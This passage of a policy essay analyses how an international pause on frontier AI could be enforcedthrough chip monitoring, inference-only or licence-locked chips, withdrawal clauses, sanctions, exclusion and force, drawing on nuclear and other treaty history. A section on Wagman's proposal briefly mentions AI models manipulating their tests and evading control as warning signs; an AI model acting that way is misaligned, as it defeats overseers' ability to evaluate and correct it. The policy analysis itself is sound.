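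If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues from the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. If the follower instead complied for 24 months and then secretly resumed, with far more chips available, it would close the same gap in 5.74 months.

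The less time a country has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter its rival, and neither country will spend more than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If both countries commit to verified safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. All of these durations are well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

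Gan presents the figures as a scenario, not as estimates, and they depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, but it depends on the assumption that chips keep accumulating. A pause that also stopped the growth of training hardware would remove the cause of this effect, though better algorithms could still shorten the breakout time.

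### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes to do this. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. Governments would halt production of chips that can train new frontier models, and factories would make "inference-only" chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. Designers could also limit them to models that had passed safety tests.

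The extreme version is a chip with a single model's parameters fixed in its circuits, so it cannot train that model any further. The Toronto company Taalas has put Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on a chip called the HC1, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Taalas says the chip produces text 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, but nobody had published an independent test. Frontier models are many times larger, so the HC1 does not prove that the approach would work for them.

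The commercial drawback of these chips is that a better model soon makes them obsolete. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out in an op-ed for Mint that a pause would largely remove this drawback. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones spread.

Until then, governments would have to register the existing chips and check that nobody trained new models on them. They could slow the connections between racks of chips, much as Scher and Thiergart suggested. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests replacing cables that carry about 400 gigabytes a second with links that carry 100 megabytes a second, about 4,000 times less. Fithian concedes that the verification tools still need work.

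Holliday says the pause would last "maybe 10 years". The op-ed says a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The plan assumes that the United States and China each want to pause if they can confirm that the other is pausing too. Fithian thinks outsiders could slow a superpower that refused, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than reaching an agreement.

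The case for the plan also relies on the scale of frontier training. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be hard to disguise as other work. Krueger (2026), who also co-wrote the paper, writes in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that governments could probably locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. He adds that nobody could use inference-only chips to advance the frontier, even if they stole or smuggled them.

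Breakout time depends heavily on how many chips the census misses. If governments missed 0.1 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 20,000 would remain. At 40 percent of peak speed, these would need five months to perform 10^26 FLOP and four years to perform 10^27. The AI Futures Project expects a census to miss 1.5 percent, which would need only about three months for the larger run, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the untraced share even higher.

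Better algorithms are an even bigger problem for a ten-year pause. If they kept cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, it would fall about 59,000-fold over a decade, and a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need two. Progress would presumably slow a great deal, since researchers need training chips for their experiments. But a pause could last ten years only if progress slowed almost to a halt, and the proposal to replace the chips does not guarantee that. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same reservation when it says that states can probably find every relevant data centre so long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips.

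Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge several other difficulties. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience for a long pause. Governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly, since a factory that makes inference-only chips might also be able to make training chips. The companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists. The three also suggest keeping some training chips in "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use them openly. A host government could seize such a site, so its size and location would affect the breakout time.

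The plan also depends on the approved models being safe to run. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training, even on small clusters. Chips that run only approved models would help, but the old chips would remain a danger until governments collected them.

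### Monitoring chips or locking them

Under most of the proposals described so far, chips can still train new models, and inspectors check that nobody uses them to do so. A government that expelled the inspectors could start training immediately. China probably has around two million H100-equivalents, if the middle estimate of smuggling is right. If it could use all of them for one run at 40 percent of peak speed, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks.

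Inference-only chips and chips that need a licence to run would slow an open breach. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the chip generates a random number and an outside authority licenses the chip by signing that number with a secret key. Circuits in the chip check the signature, and the chip stops working without a valid one. In one of the paper's calculations, every section of a chip needs a new licence twice a day, so a government that stopped receiving licences would lose its computing power within a day.

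The effect of licensing depends largely on who holds the key used to issue licences. A government that issued its own could still leave the treaty. If a rival held the key, it could switch off the country's AI services in an unrelated dispute, and few governments would accept that. Requiring both governments to approve each licence would let either of them do the same. Existing chips also lack the circuits needed to enforce licences, so licensing could not control them.

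Locks have the less obvious drawback of slowing a state's response to cheating. Suppose a state has hidden 20,000 training chips and its rival discovers this. If the rival still has two million monitored chips, it can restart training with 100 times as much computing power and soon overtake the cheat. But if it has replaced all its chips with inference-only ones, it would have to wait months for its factories to produce new training chips, and only the cheat could train in the meantime.

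| | Monitored chips | Inference-only chips |
|---|---|---|
| A state that breaks out openly | Can use all its chips at once | Must rely on hidden chips or make new ones |
| Its rivals | Can also restart at once | Have to make new chips too |
| A cheat with a hidden cluster | Has a short lead | Could lead for months or longer |

A secret cheat therefore gains a smaller lead under monitoring, while locking makes breaking out harder. The choice depends on which danger governments fear most. If they fear that a rival will gain an advantage, keeping their own chips ready is a good deterrent. Gan's model relies on this deterrent, since its governments respond to cheating by restarting development. If they fear ASI itself, restarting the race defeats the purpose of the treaty. Locking is then better, but the other states need a way to stop a cheat other than outrunning it.

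The United States and China might also disagree about whether to monitor training chips or give them up. The United States has far more chips, so if the chips were only monitored, it would start any renewed race with a large advantage. China might well prefer that both sides give up their training chips, at least if it trusted the count.

### Leaving a treaty lawfully

States can also leave most arms-control treaties legally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member has to explain those events and give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, but nobody has to approve its reasons.

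North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, it announced its withdrawal, but suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. It kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, in storage under international monitoring.

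That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council discussed the matter but took no action, and North Korea extracted the plutonium from the rods. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, 45 months after announcing its withdrawal.

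The other governments had far longer than the treaty's three months, and they knew from the first day what North Korea was doing. More time would not have helped much, because they could not agree on a response that would work. The fuel rods also show the weakness of monitoring material without removing it. Iran had to send most of its enriched uranium abroad, but North Korea's rods stayed in the country, and it only had to break some seals to get at them.

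The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the NPT's record to argue against a similar treaty for AI. It counts four more nuclear-armed states since the treaty began, including North Korea and Pakistan, and credits American protection of allies with stopping others from building weapons. But Pakistan, India and Israel never joined the NPT, so North Korea is the only one of the four that left it to build a bomb. The treaty's record therefore looks better than the article suggests, although even one such exit might end a pause on ASI.

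The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website tries to prevent an exit like North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state must give 12 months' notice and remove its AI chips before it leaves. A state the size of China, with two million chips in about 250,000 eight-chip servers, would have to hand over nearly 700 servers a day during the notice period, which would be a large but feasible operation.

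A state that wants to leave in order to build ASI would rather keep its chips. The clause may still be useful, because a state that gives notice but keeps its chips is plainly in breach, and the other parties need not argue about its motives. They would learn of the breach sooner if the treaty required the chips to stop working on the day the state gave notice. With working chips, a well-equipped state might need only a few weeks of the 12-month notice period to build ASI.

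The rule would also have to cover chip factories, or the state could replace what it had given up. It is hard to imagine any Chinese government agreeing to dismantle its chip industry as a condition of leaving a treaty. The United States would probably be no more willing to surrender the data centres that its largest companies depend on.

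## Sanctions, exclusion and retaliation in kind

Governments that catch a state training a forbidden model, or refusing to hand over its chips, still have to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", when diplomats were working out how to detect violations of a proposed nuclear test ban. Roberts (2001) summarises the argument in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. A government planning a violation considers how other states will react once they find out. If it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" their reaction, even near-certain detection will not stop it. Iklé had made the same point in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). In the terms used earlier, a high detection probability deters little if the loss L is small.

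### Why governments overlook breaches

Iklé expected the injured government to hesitate, because a strong response might endanger policies it cared about more. The United States later behaved this way toward Pakistan. It cut off aid in 1979 because Pakistan was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help, and in 1981 it waived the sanctions and offered some $3 billion in aid. It cut off most aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so broke no promise under it, but the United States wanted to stop the programme and still treated that goal as secondary for a decade.

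States have even less reason to act when a breach does not threaten them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian members in Iraq's. Governments may also dispute the evidence because that is easier than helping to punish the violator. The Reagan administration made the evidence easier to dispute in the 1980s, when it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia but failed to convince many friendly governments.

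Governments that doubt the danger of ASI would see a Chinese breach of a pause treaty as America's problem, or an American breach as China's. The treaty might therefore attract fewer enforcers than it should, given that an ASI project in theory threatens everyone. An American president in the middle of trade talks might also prefer to ask Beijing about a suspicious building than to accuse it of a breach.

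### Retaliation in kind

States injured by a treaty violation can respond by suspending their own obligations. The United States did this over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 agreement that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and more than four years of complaints did not resolve the dispute. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations a day later. The treaty ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

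Russia lost little when the treaty ended. It kept its missile and no longer had to deny that the missile broke the treaty. The United States could again build missiles of the banned kind, as Russia already had. It had another reason to want this, since China had never joined the treaty and most of China's land-based missiles were of that kind. Both countries could accept the end of the treaty because each could still deter a nuclear attack.

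Iklé called responses of this sort "restorative" because they return both sides to where they would have been without a treaty. He thought them a poor deterrent, because a cheat gains if nobody notices and is no worse off than before if somebody does.

The earlier example of two states that can each pause or race shows how poor a sanction retaliation in kind is. At a 2 percent risk of ruin, a state that races alone gains 78, and if both race each gets −20. If the other state detects the breach at once and races too, the cheat loses 20 compared with compliance, so deterrence needs a detection probability above 78/98, or 0.80. If the risk of ruin rises to 5 percent when both states race, each gets −50 and the required probability falls to 0.61. The threat then deters better, but only because carrying it out endangers the state that makes it as much as the cheat.

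A government that fears ASI might therefore not carry out the threat. In the earlier case where competition raises the risk of ruin from 20 to 30 percent, joining the race yields −300 and staying paused yields −280. A cheat that knew its rival reasoned this way could ignore the threat. Iklé preferred "punitive" measures, which leave the violator worse off than if there had never been a treaty, but he warned that these require spending more on defence and accepting a greater risk of an arms race. For states trying to prevent ASI, that greater risk would defeat the purpose.

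Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other side. In a treaty with many parties, a state that the breach particularly affects may suspend its obligations toward the violator. If the treaty is one in which a serious breach by one party radically changes the position of every party, any other party may suspend the whole treaty for itself. Arms-control agreements are the usual example. Under this rule, a secret training run in one small country might entitle every other country to resume training. The convention lets treaties set their own rules on breach instead, and drafters of a pause would have good reason to do so.

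A pause agreement could let states respond to a violation by suspending minor obligations while keeping the main one. After Russia suspended New START in 2023 and stopped sharing data about its nuclear forces, the United States withheld its own data and refused visas to Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads. Under a pause, a state might stop giving advance notice of chip transfers until its rival opened a suspected site. This would do little harm to a violator that wanted less inspection anyway, and it would leave both sides with less information about each other.

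### Exclusion

Other states can punish a violator without committing the same violation, by denying it other benefits. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use that word for enforcement in which a community denies a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. They are answering the old objection that international law is not really law because it has no police. Medieval Iceland had no police either, and they think most international law today works through outcasting by other states.

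States cannot always respond to a violation by withholding the same benefit that the violator withheld. No government would torture its own citizens to punish another government for torture. Releasing more CFCs to punish a state that damaged the ozone layer would harm everyone. A pause has the same problem, because every state is safer if nobody builds ASI, and other states cannot take that safety away from the violator alone. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that a treaty can get around this by creating benefits that only members in good standing enjoy.

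The Montreal Protocol lets its members trade the controlled chemicals with each other but not with outsiders, so a country that stayed out would lose most of its suppliers and customers. Members that break the rules can lose their trading rights too. Every country eventually joined. Economists such as Scott Barrett give the trade ban much of the credit, although a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes also began in the early 1990s.

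The parties to the Montreal Protocol have been more reluctant to use trade measures against members than against non-members. When Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, they restricted its CFC exports but also helped find money to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. They never restricted China's trade over CFC-11. The threat of trade measures has mainly helped bring countries into the treaty.

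Exclusion can also lead a country to withdraw further. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that accept inspections can get technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In June 1994 the IAEA's board suspended this help to North Korea, and North Korea left the agency within days.

A treaty can make exclusion nearly automatic if the rule is clear enough. Under the convention on trade in endangered species (CITES), customs officials turn back any listed plant or animal without the right documents, and nobody has to decide whether a government has acted in bad faith. Hathaway and Shapiro note that this works even if only one of the two trading countries has joined. Exporters could apply a similar rule to AI chips by refusing to ship any unless the treaty's inspectors have certified that they are going to a declared facility. Treaties usually require a neutral body to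 rule before states not directly harmed by a breach join in broader penalties, because governments may otherwise use an accusation as an excuse for protectionism. If the breakout time is short, there may not be time for such a ruling.

Hathaway and Shapiro concede that outcasting has limits. It can do nothing to a country that has already cut itself off, as Myanmar's military government had done. It also favours powerful countries. When the World Trade Organization ruled that American restrictions on internet gambling had harmed Antigua, it allowed the island to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Antigua, which got more than half of its imports from the United States, had not done so by 2011. Outcasting is also weaker when it depends on the outcast's cooperation. A country can stop buying from a violator without the violator's consent, but a port that orders an unsafe ship to stay may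 need force if the crew tries to sail.

This last limit matters a great deal for AI. Chip makers can refuse to sell to a violator, and cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, can close its account. But neither can switch off an ordinary chip already in the violator's building.

### How often sanctions work

Economic sanctions extend exclusion to trade and finance in general. The best-known study of their record is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. Its 1990 edition covers 115 cases since 1914 and counts 40 of them, about a third, as successes. It scores each case from one to four on how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed to that result. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiplied together come to nine or more.

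The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five, or about 4 percent of all cases. Of the rest, he found that military force had settled 18, the target had never conceded in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that Pape had set the standard too high by giving sanctions no credit when they worked alongside force. This reply seems fair if the question is whether sanctions help, but it gives less support to the hope that they could replace force in a pause treaty.

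Both counts leave out states that gave in before anyone punished them. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that this omission hides most of the benefit of sanctions. Since the late 1970s, when the US Congress passed laws that made the threat credible, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to stop those already under way. Nearly a dozen states began such programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since (Brown University, *Nicholas Miller*).

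The success rate of imposed sanctions can understate their effect because it leaves out states deterred by the threat alone. Suppose 20 states are tempted to build a bomb, and the threat of sanctions stops 15 of them because they depend heavily on the United States. The other five go ahead, and sanctions persuade one to give up. The recorded success rate would be 20 percent, although the policy stopped 16 of the 20 states.

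The decline has other possible causes. In a roundtable on Miller's later book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Julia Macdonald pointed out that exporters of nuclear technology also tightened their controls in the mid-1970s, which makes the effect of sanctions hard to isolate. Andrew Coe argued that the Soviet Union, in tacit cooperation with Washington, had also discouraged its own allies from getting nuclear weapons, and that American pressure would not have been enough without Soviet cooperation.

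Coe's point is encouraging for a pause led by the United States and China, since together they have influence over most other countries. Miller's theory also fits the states that matter most in the chip supply chain. South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear programmes under American pressure, and both still rely on the United States for protection, as does the Netherlands through NATO. But the theory predicts success only when the target depends heavily on the country making the threat. It does not predict that either superpower could deter the other, and neither used sanctions to stop the other from having nuclear weapons.

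### Iran

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, after the country refused to stop enriching uranium. These early measures mainly restricted trade in nuclear and missile technology. The pressure became severe in 2012, when the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half within about two years, and its economy shrank. Yet between 2006 and 2013 Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000.

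In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, and two years later Iran accepted the limits on its stockpile and centrifuges. The sanctions contributed to this, but Washington had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included an unusual mechanism called snapback to keep Russia or China from using their vetoes to protect Iran. Any remaining party to the deal could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously violating it. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote.

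Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. Iran had by then exceeded the nuclear deal's limits for six years, and Israeli and American bombing had already damaged its enrichment plants. Attempts in the Security Council to extend the sanctions relief failed, and the sanctions returned in the last days of September. Russia and China called their return legally void. The immediate effect was limited, since American sanctions had already cut Iran off from most of the world's banks and China was buying around nine-tenths of Iran's exported oil.

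A pause treaty could borrow this procedure. The parties would agree on penalties in advance, and the penalties would take effect unless a council voted to stop them, so a government that wanted to ignore a violation would have to do so openly. But the Iran case also shows that a great power can refuse to apply sanctions it opposes, even after they take effect under the agreed rules. If China were accused, it would not take part in the sanctions, and states that depend on Chinese trade might also refuse, as Russia did over Iran.

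The deal also came almost nine years after the first UN sanctions and about three years after the severe ones, while a secret training run might take months. Sanctions are therefore more useful for deterring a government that has not started a run than for stopping one that has.

Sanctions also work only if the target believes that complying will end them. Miller (2019) recommends that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, for instance by guaranteeing exports to the target, and stop tying it to other disputes. Any Chinese government considering a pause will remember that Iran got less relief than it expected after 2015, because many European banks stayed away for fear of the remaining American sanctions. It will also remember that the United States reimposed the sanctions it had lifted in 2018, while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance.

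### Chips, cloud access and trade

Cutting off the supply of chips is the most obvious penalty for breaking a pause. Its effect depends on how many chips the violator already has. The table shows how long a state would need for a training run of 10^27 FLOP if it got no more chips and ran all its existing ones at 40 percent of peak speed. The last column assumes that better algorithms have cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year for two years.

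| H100-equivalents when supplies stop | Time to do the work of 10^27 FLOP | The same, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16 years | 21 months |
| 20,000 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 290 days | 1 month |
| 2,000,000 | 2 weeks | 2 days |

If its chip imports were cut off, a small state with 5,000 chips could achieve little, but China, with about two million, could finish a prohibited training run before most governments had agreed on a response. A state could also stockpile chips before a breach, so cutting off imports works best when inspectors have already kept its stock small.

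The United States has already used up much of this threat by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), an Epoch Times article, reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 15 November aimed at Chinese companies that get access to American AI chips through data centres in third countries. On the same day, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. A Chinese spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings". A treaty could offer to lift the restrictions in return for compliance, but more chips would also shorten China's breakout time, so inference-only chips would be a safer reward.

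Cloud access is easier to withdraw because the chips stay with the provider, which can end the service in minutes, and the customer has no chips to seize. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company, though it restored them within days. Suspending access would easily stop a breach that used rented chips, but a government planning a breach would be unlikely to rent them from a rival's companies. Each suspension also gives other countries a reason to build their own data centres. The measure would hardly work against the United States, because its companies own the largest cloud services.

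Trade penalties extend beyond AI. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests making access to markets conditional on meeting global safety standards, much as the Montreal Protocol does for ozone-depleting chemicals. Losing American, European and Chinese customers would be ruinous for a small exporting country. China is much less exposed to any single country, and its exports to the United States in 2024 were roughly 3 percent of its economic output. Losing them would be serious, but a government that expected ASI to bring lasting dominance might accept it.

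Both great powers can also retaliate. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China answered with tariffs of 125 percent and limits on exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. By November neither government had found a trade penalty that hurt the other much more than itself, and both had backed down. The United States suspended for a year a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms, and China suspended its newest controls on rare earths.

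The United States would be the hardest state to sanction, since many potential enforcers depend on it. In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could use their hold on the chip supply chain to stop American AI companies' expansion within months, but either is very unlikely to do so while it relies on the American military. Restricting China's rare earth exports is probably the strongest economic threat any state could make against an American breach.

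The US-China coalition that Scher and colleagues propose could put overwhelming economic pressure on any third state, but it would have no comparable way to discipline the United States or China.

### Leaving the cost to others

Sanctions also cost the countries that impose them. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after Washington restricted sales of one of its chips to China in April 2025. Each government therefore has a reason to leave enforcement to others. Suppose ten states could sanction a violator. Each state that takes part loses 15 units, but its participation deters future breaches, which benefits each of the ten by 5 units. If all ten take part, each gains 50 − 15 = 35 units. But any one state does 10 units better by staying out, whatever the others do, and if all ten reason this way, none will impose sanctions.

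The temptation may be stronger than this, because a country that stays out can take over the trade that others give up. China bought Iranian oil at a discount. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, which suggests that evading an embargo can be very profitable.

Hathaway and Shapiro say that a treaty should make outcasting compulsory when it is costly. The UN arms embargo on South Africa was voluntary from 1963 until 1977 and did not end apartheid in that time. The sanctions on Libya after the 1988 bombing of a passenger plane over Lockerbie were binding on all UN members, and Libya eventually handed over two suspects for trial. The comparison is only suggestive, because handing over two men is a much smaller concession than ending apartheid. Compulsory sanctions also need wide agreement. Britain and France abstained even on the voluntary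 embargo of South Africa, and the United States or China could veto any Security Council sanctions against itself.

When states join a pause treaty, they could commit to imposing sanctions on violators, which would avoid the need to go through the Security Council. A member that refused to apply the sanctions would be in breach of the treaty, though other states would have to be willing to punish that breach too. Members could also share the cost of sanctions, for example through a fund that compensates chip makers for lost sales.

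### A pact without trust

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, September 2026) proposes a pact that relies heavily on penalties. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks that Washington and Beijing will not agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI, but that neither gains from losing control of its own systems. She argues that they should therefore agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of development must slow or stop when those signs appear. Possible signs include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, stronger attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or unusual growth in a developer's use of computing power.

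Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and argues that the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is the rational choice. This is the condition p > G/(G + L) in words.

Wagman models her proposed penalties on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Her earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), describes how experts assess each country and how those that fall short face rising costs. She wants the G20 or a similar group to apply the same method to AI, so that countries gain market access by complying and face steadily rising costs if they don't.

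The FATF has a large advantage over ordinary sanctions because private firms impose much of the penalty. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks become warier of customers there without any government ordering them to. A 2021 IMF working paper estimated that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. Chip makers, insurers and cloud companies might be similarly cautious about a country on an AI list, so it would matter less if some governments left enforcement to others.

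The FATF's record against large countries is much weaker. Its 2016 assessment of the United States gave the lowest possible rating to American rules for identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but by the end of 2025 it had not put Russia on the grey list or the stricter black list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. The black list then consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

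The warning signs would also be harder to check than a limit on training. Outsiders can see a new data centre, but only a company's staff know how much of its research is done by AI, and a government that wanted to continue would have a strong incentive to dispute the figure. Wagman suggests that independent evaluators inside AI companies could supply some of the information. She adds that this leaves open whether one government can trust evaluators in the other's laboratories.

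The London think tank Chatham House doubts that the United States or China would accept enforceable rules at present. The United States has the leading companies and prefers to shield them from regulation, and China cannot let outsiders examine its model weights and training. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. Wagman fears the same delay and wants governments to agree on the warning signs beforehand, because pausing may be too late once a model can evade control.

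## Military force in the record of treaty enforcement

When economic pressure fails or would work too slowly, states can use force. Sometimes a treaty or the UN Security Council allows it, but in other cases a state cites a treaty and decides for itself that another state has broken it. The table sorts the main cases by who permitted the force and whether anyone other than the attacker had found a breach beforehand.

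| Target | Permission for force | Earlier finding of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Slave ships, from 1817 | Search treaties with the ship's own state | None; joint courts judged each ship after capture |
| Brazilian slave ships, 1845–1850 | A British statute citing an 1826 treaty | None |
| The Ruhr, 1923 | A disputed clause of the Versailles Treaty | Reparation Commission, by three votes to one |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | None | None; inspectors had reported compliance |
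| Iraq, 1991–1998 | Security Council ceasefire terms, read broadly | Security Council |
| Iraq, 2003 | The same terms, on a reading that France, Russia and China rejected | Security Council |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | None | None; inspectors reached one in 2011 |
| Syria, 2017 and 2018 | None | International investigators, for earlier attacks |
| Iran, 2025 | None | IAEA board, one day before |

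### The Ruhr and the Rhineland

The Versailles Treaty of 1919 required Germany to pay reparations, partly in coal and timber. If Germany deliberately defaulted, the Allies could take economic reprisals and "such other measures" as they thought necessary, and Germany agreed not to treat these as acts of war. The Reparation Commission twice found Germany in default, with the British member dissenting. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region. The German and British governments argued that the clause did not cover a military occupation.

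The German government told workers in the Ruhr not to cooperate and printed money to support them, which helped turn high inflation into hyperinflation. About 130 Germans died in clashes with the occupying forces. In September Berlin gave up its resistance and France began to collect coal again, but the occupation had weakened the franc and isolated France from Britain and the United States. France had forced Germany to resume payments, but under a weaker settlement than the one it set out to enforce. The Dawes Plan of 1924 lowered the annual payments, and the agreements that came with it made it harder for France to act alone after another default. The last troops left the Ruhr in 1925.

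Versailles also banned German troops from the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium, and declared any violation a hostile act. Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, which Germany had signed voluntarily, Britain and Italy promised to help if Germany broke this rule. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent in some 20,000 troops. The breach was public and the treaties allowed a military response, but none came. French commanders greatly overestimated the German force and told ministers that they could not act without a large mobilisation. The British government did not want to fight over German soldiers entering German territory, and the League of Nations only declared that Germany had broken its obligations.

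Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later recalled him saying that German troops would have had to withdraw if the French had marched into the Rhineland in 1936. Historians disagree about whether the troops would have withdrawn without a fight. Certain detection and a clear legal right to respond did not deter Hitler, because he guessed correctly that France would not act alone.

### Searching slave ships

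Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and spent the next 60 years trying to end other countries' slave trades. In 1817 a British judge ruled in the *Le Louis* case that the navy had no right to stop foreign slave ships in peacetime, so Britain had to negotiate that right with one state after another. Its treaty with Portugal that year let the Royal Navy search Portuguese ships north of the equator and take slavers before a court with a judge from each country. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, the slave trade treaties became one of the first international regimes based on enforcing agreed norms by military force.

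These treaties stopped few ships. The United States refused to let the British search its vessels, so slavers could switch to its flag or carry false papers. The patrols caught about 10 percent of the traffic, by one estimate in *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), a study of the campaign against Brazil's slave trade. Even after a capture, the verdict could depend on whether the British or the Brazilian judge heard the case.

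Britain then went beyond the treaties. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent. In 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships, relying on an 1826 treaty in which Brazil had agreed to treat slave trading as piracy. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports and seized or burned slave ships. Brazil passed a new ban that September, and the number of slaves arriving fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851.

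Force seems to have succeeded against the Brazilian slave trade once Britain acted without Brazil's permission, but *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* gives reasons to doubt that force alone was enough. Brazil had already banned the trade in 1831, but the trade then grew. By 1850, when British pressure worked, the Brazilian state was better able to enforce a ban and its political elite had more reason to want one.

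In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost 1.8 percent of national income a year for 60 years. Naval, diplomatic and legal work accounted for only 0.05 of those 1.8 percentage points. Most of the rest came from higher sugar prices and lost trade, as states that still traded in slaves took over Britain's markets. The costs of an AI pause might be divided similarly, with governments spending far less on inspectors and soldiers than they lose by giving up more capable AI.

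Searches also caused disputes with states that were not the target. They contributed to a war scare with the United States in 1841, and French anger at British boarding parties forced Britain to suspend its search agreement with France in 1845.

### Osirak

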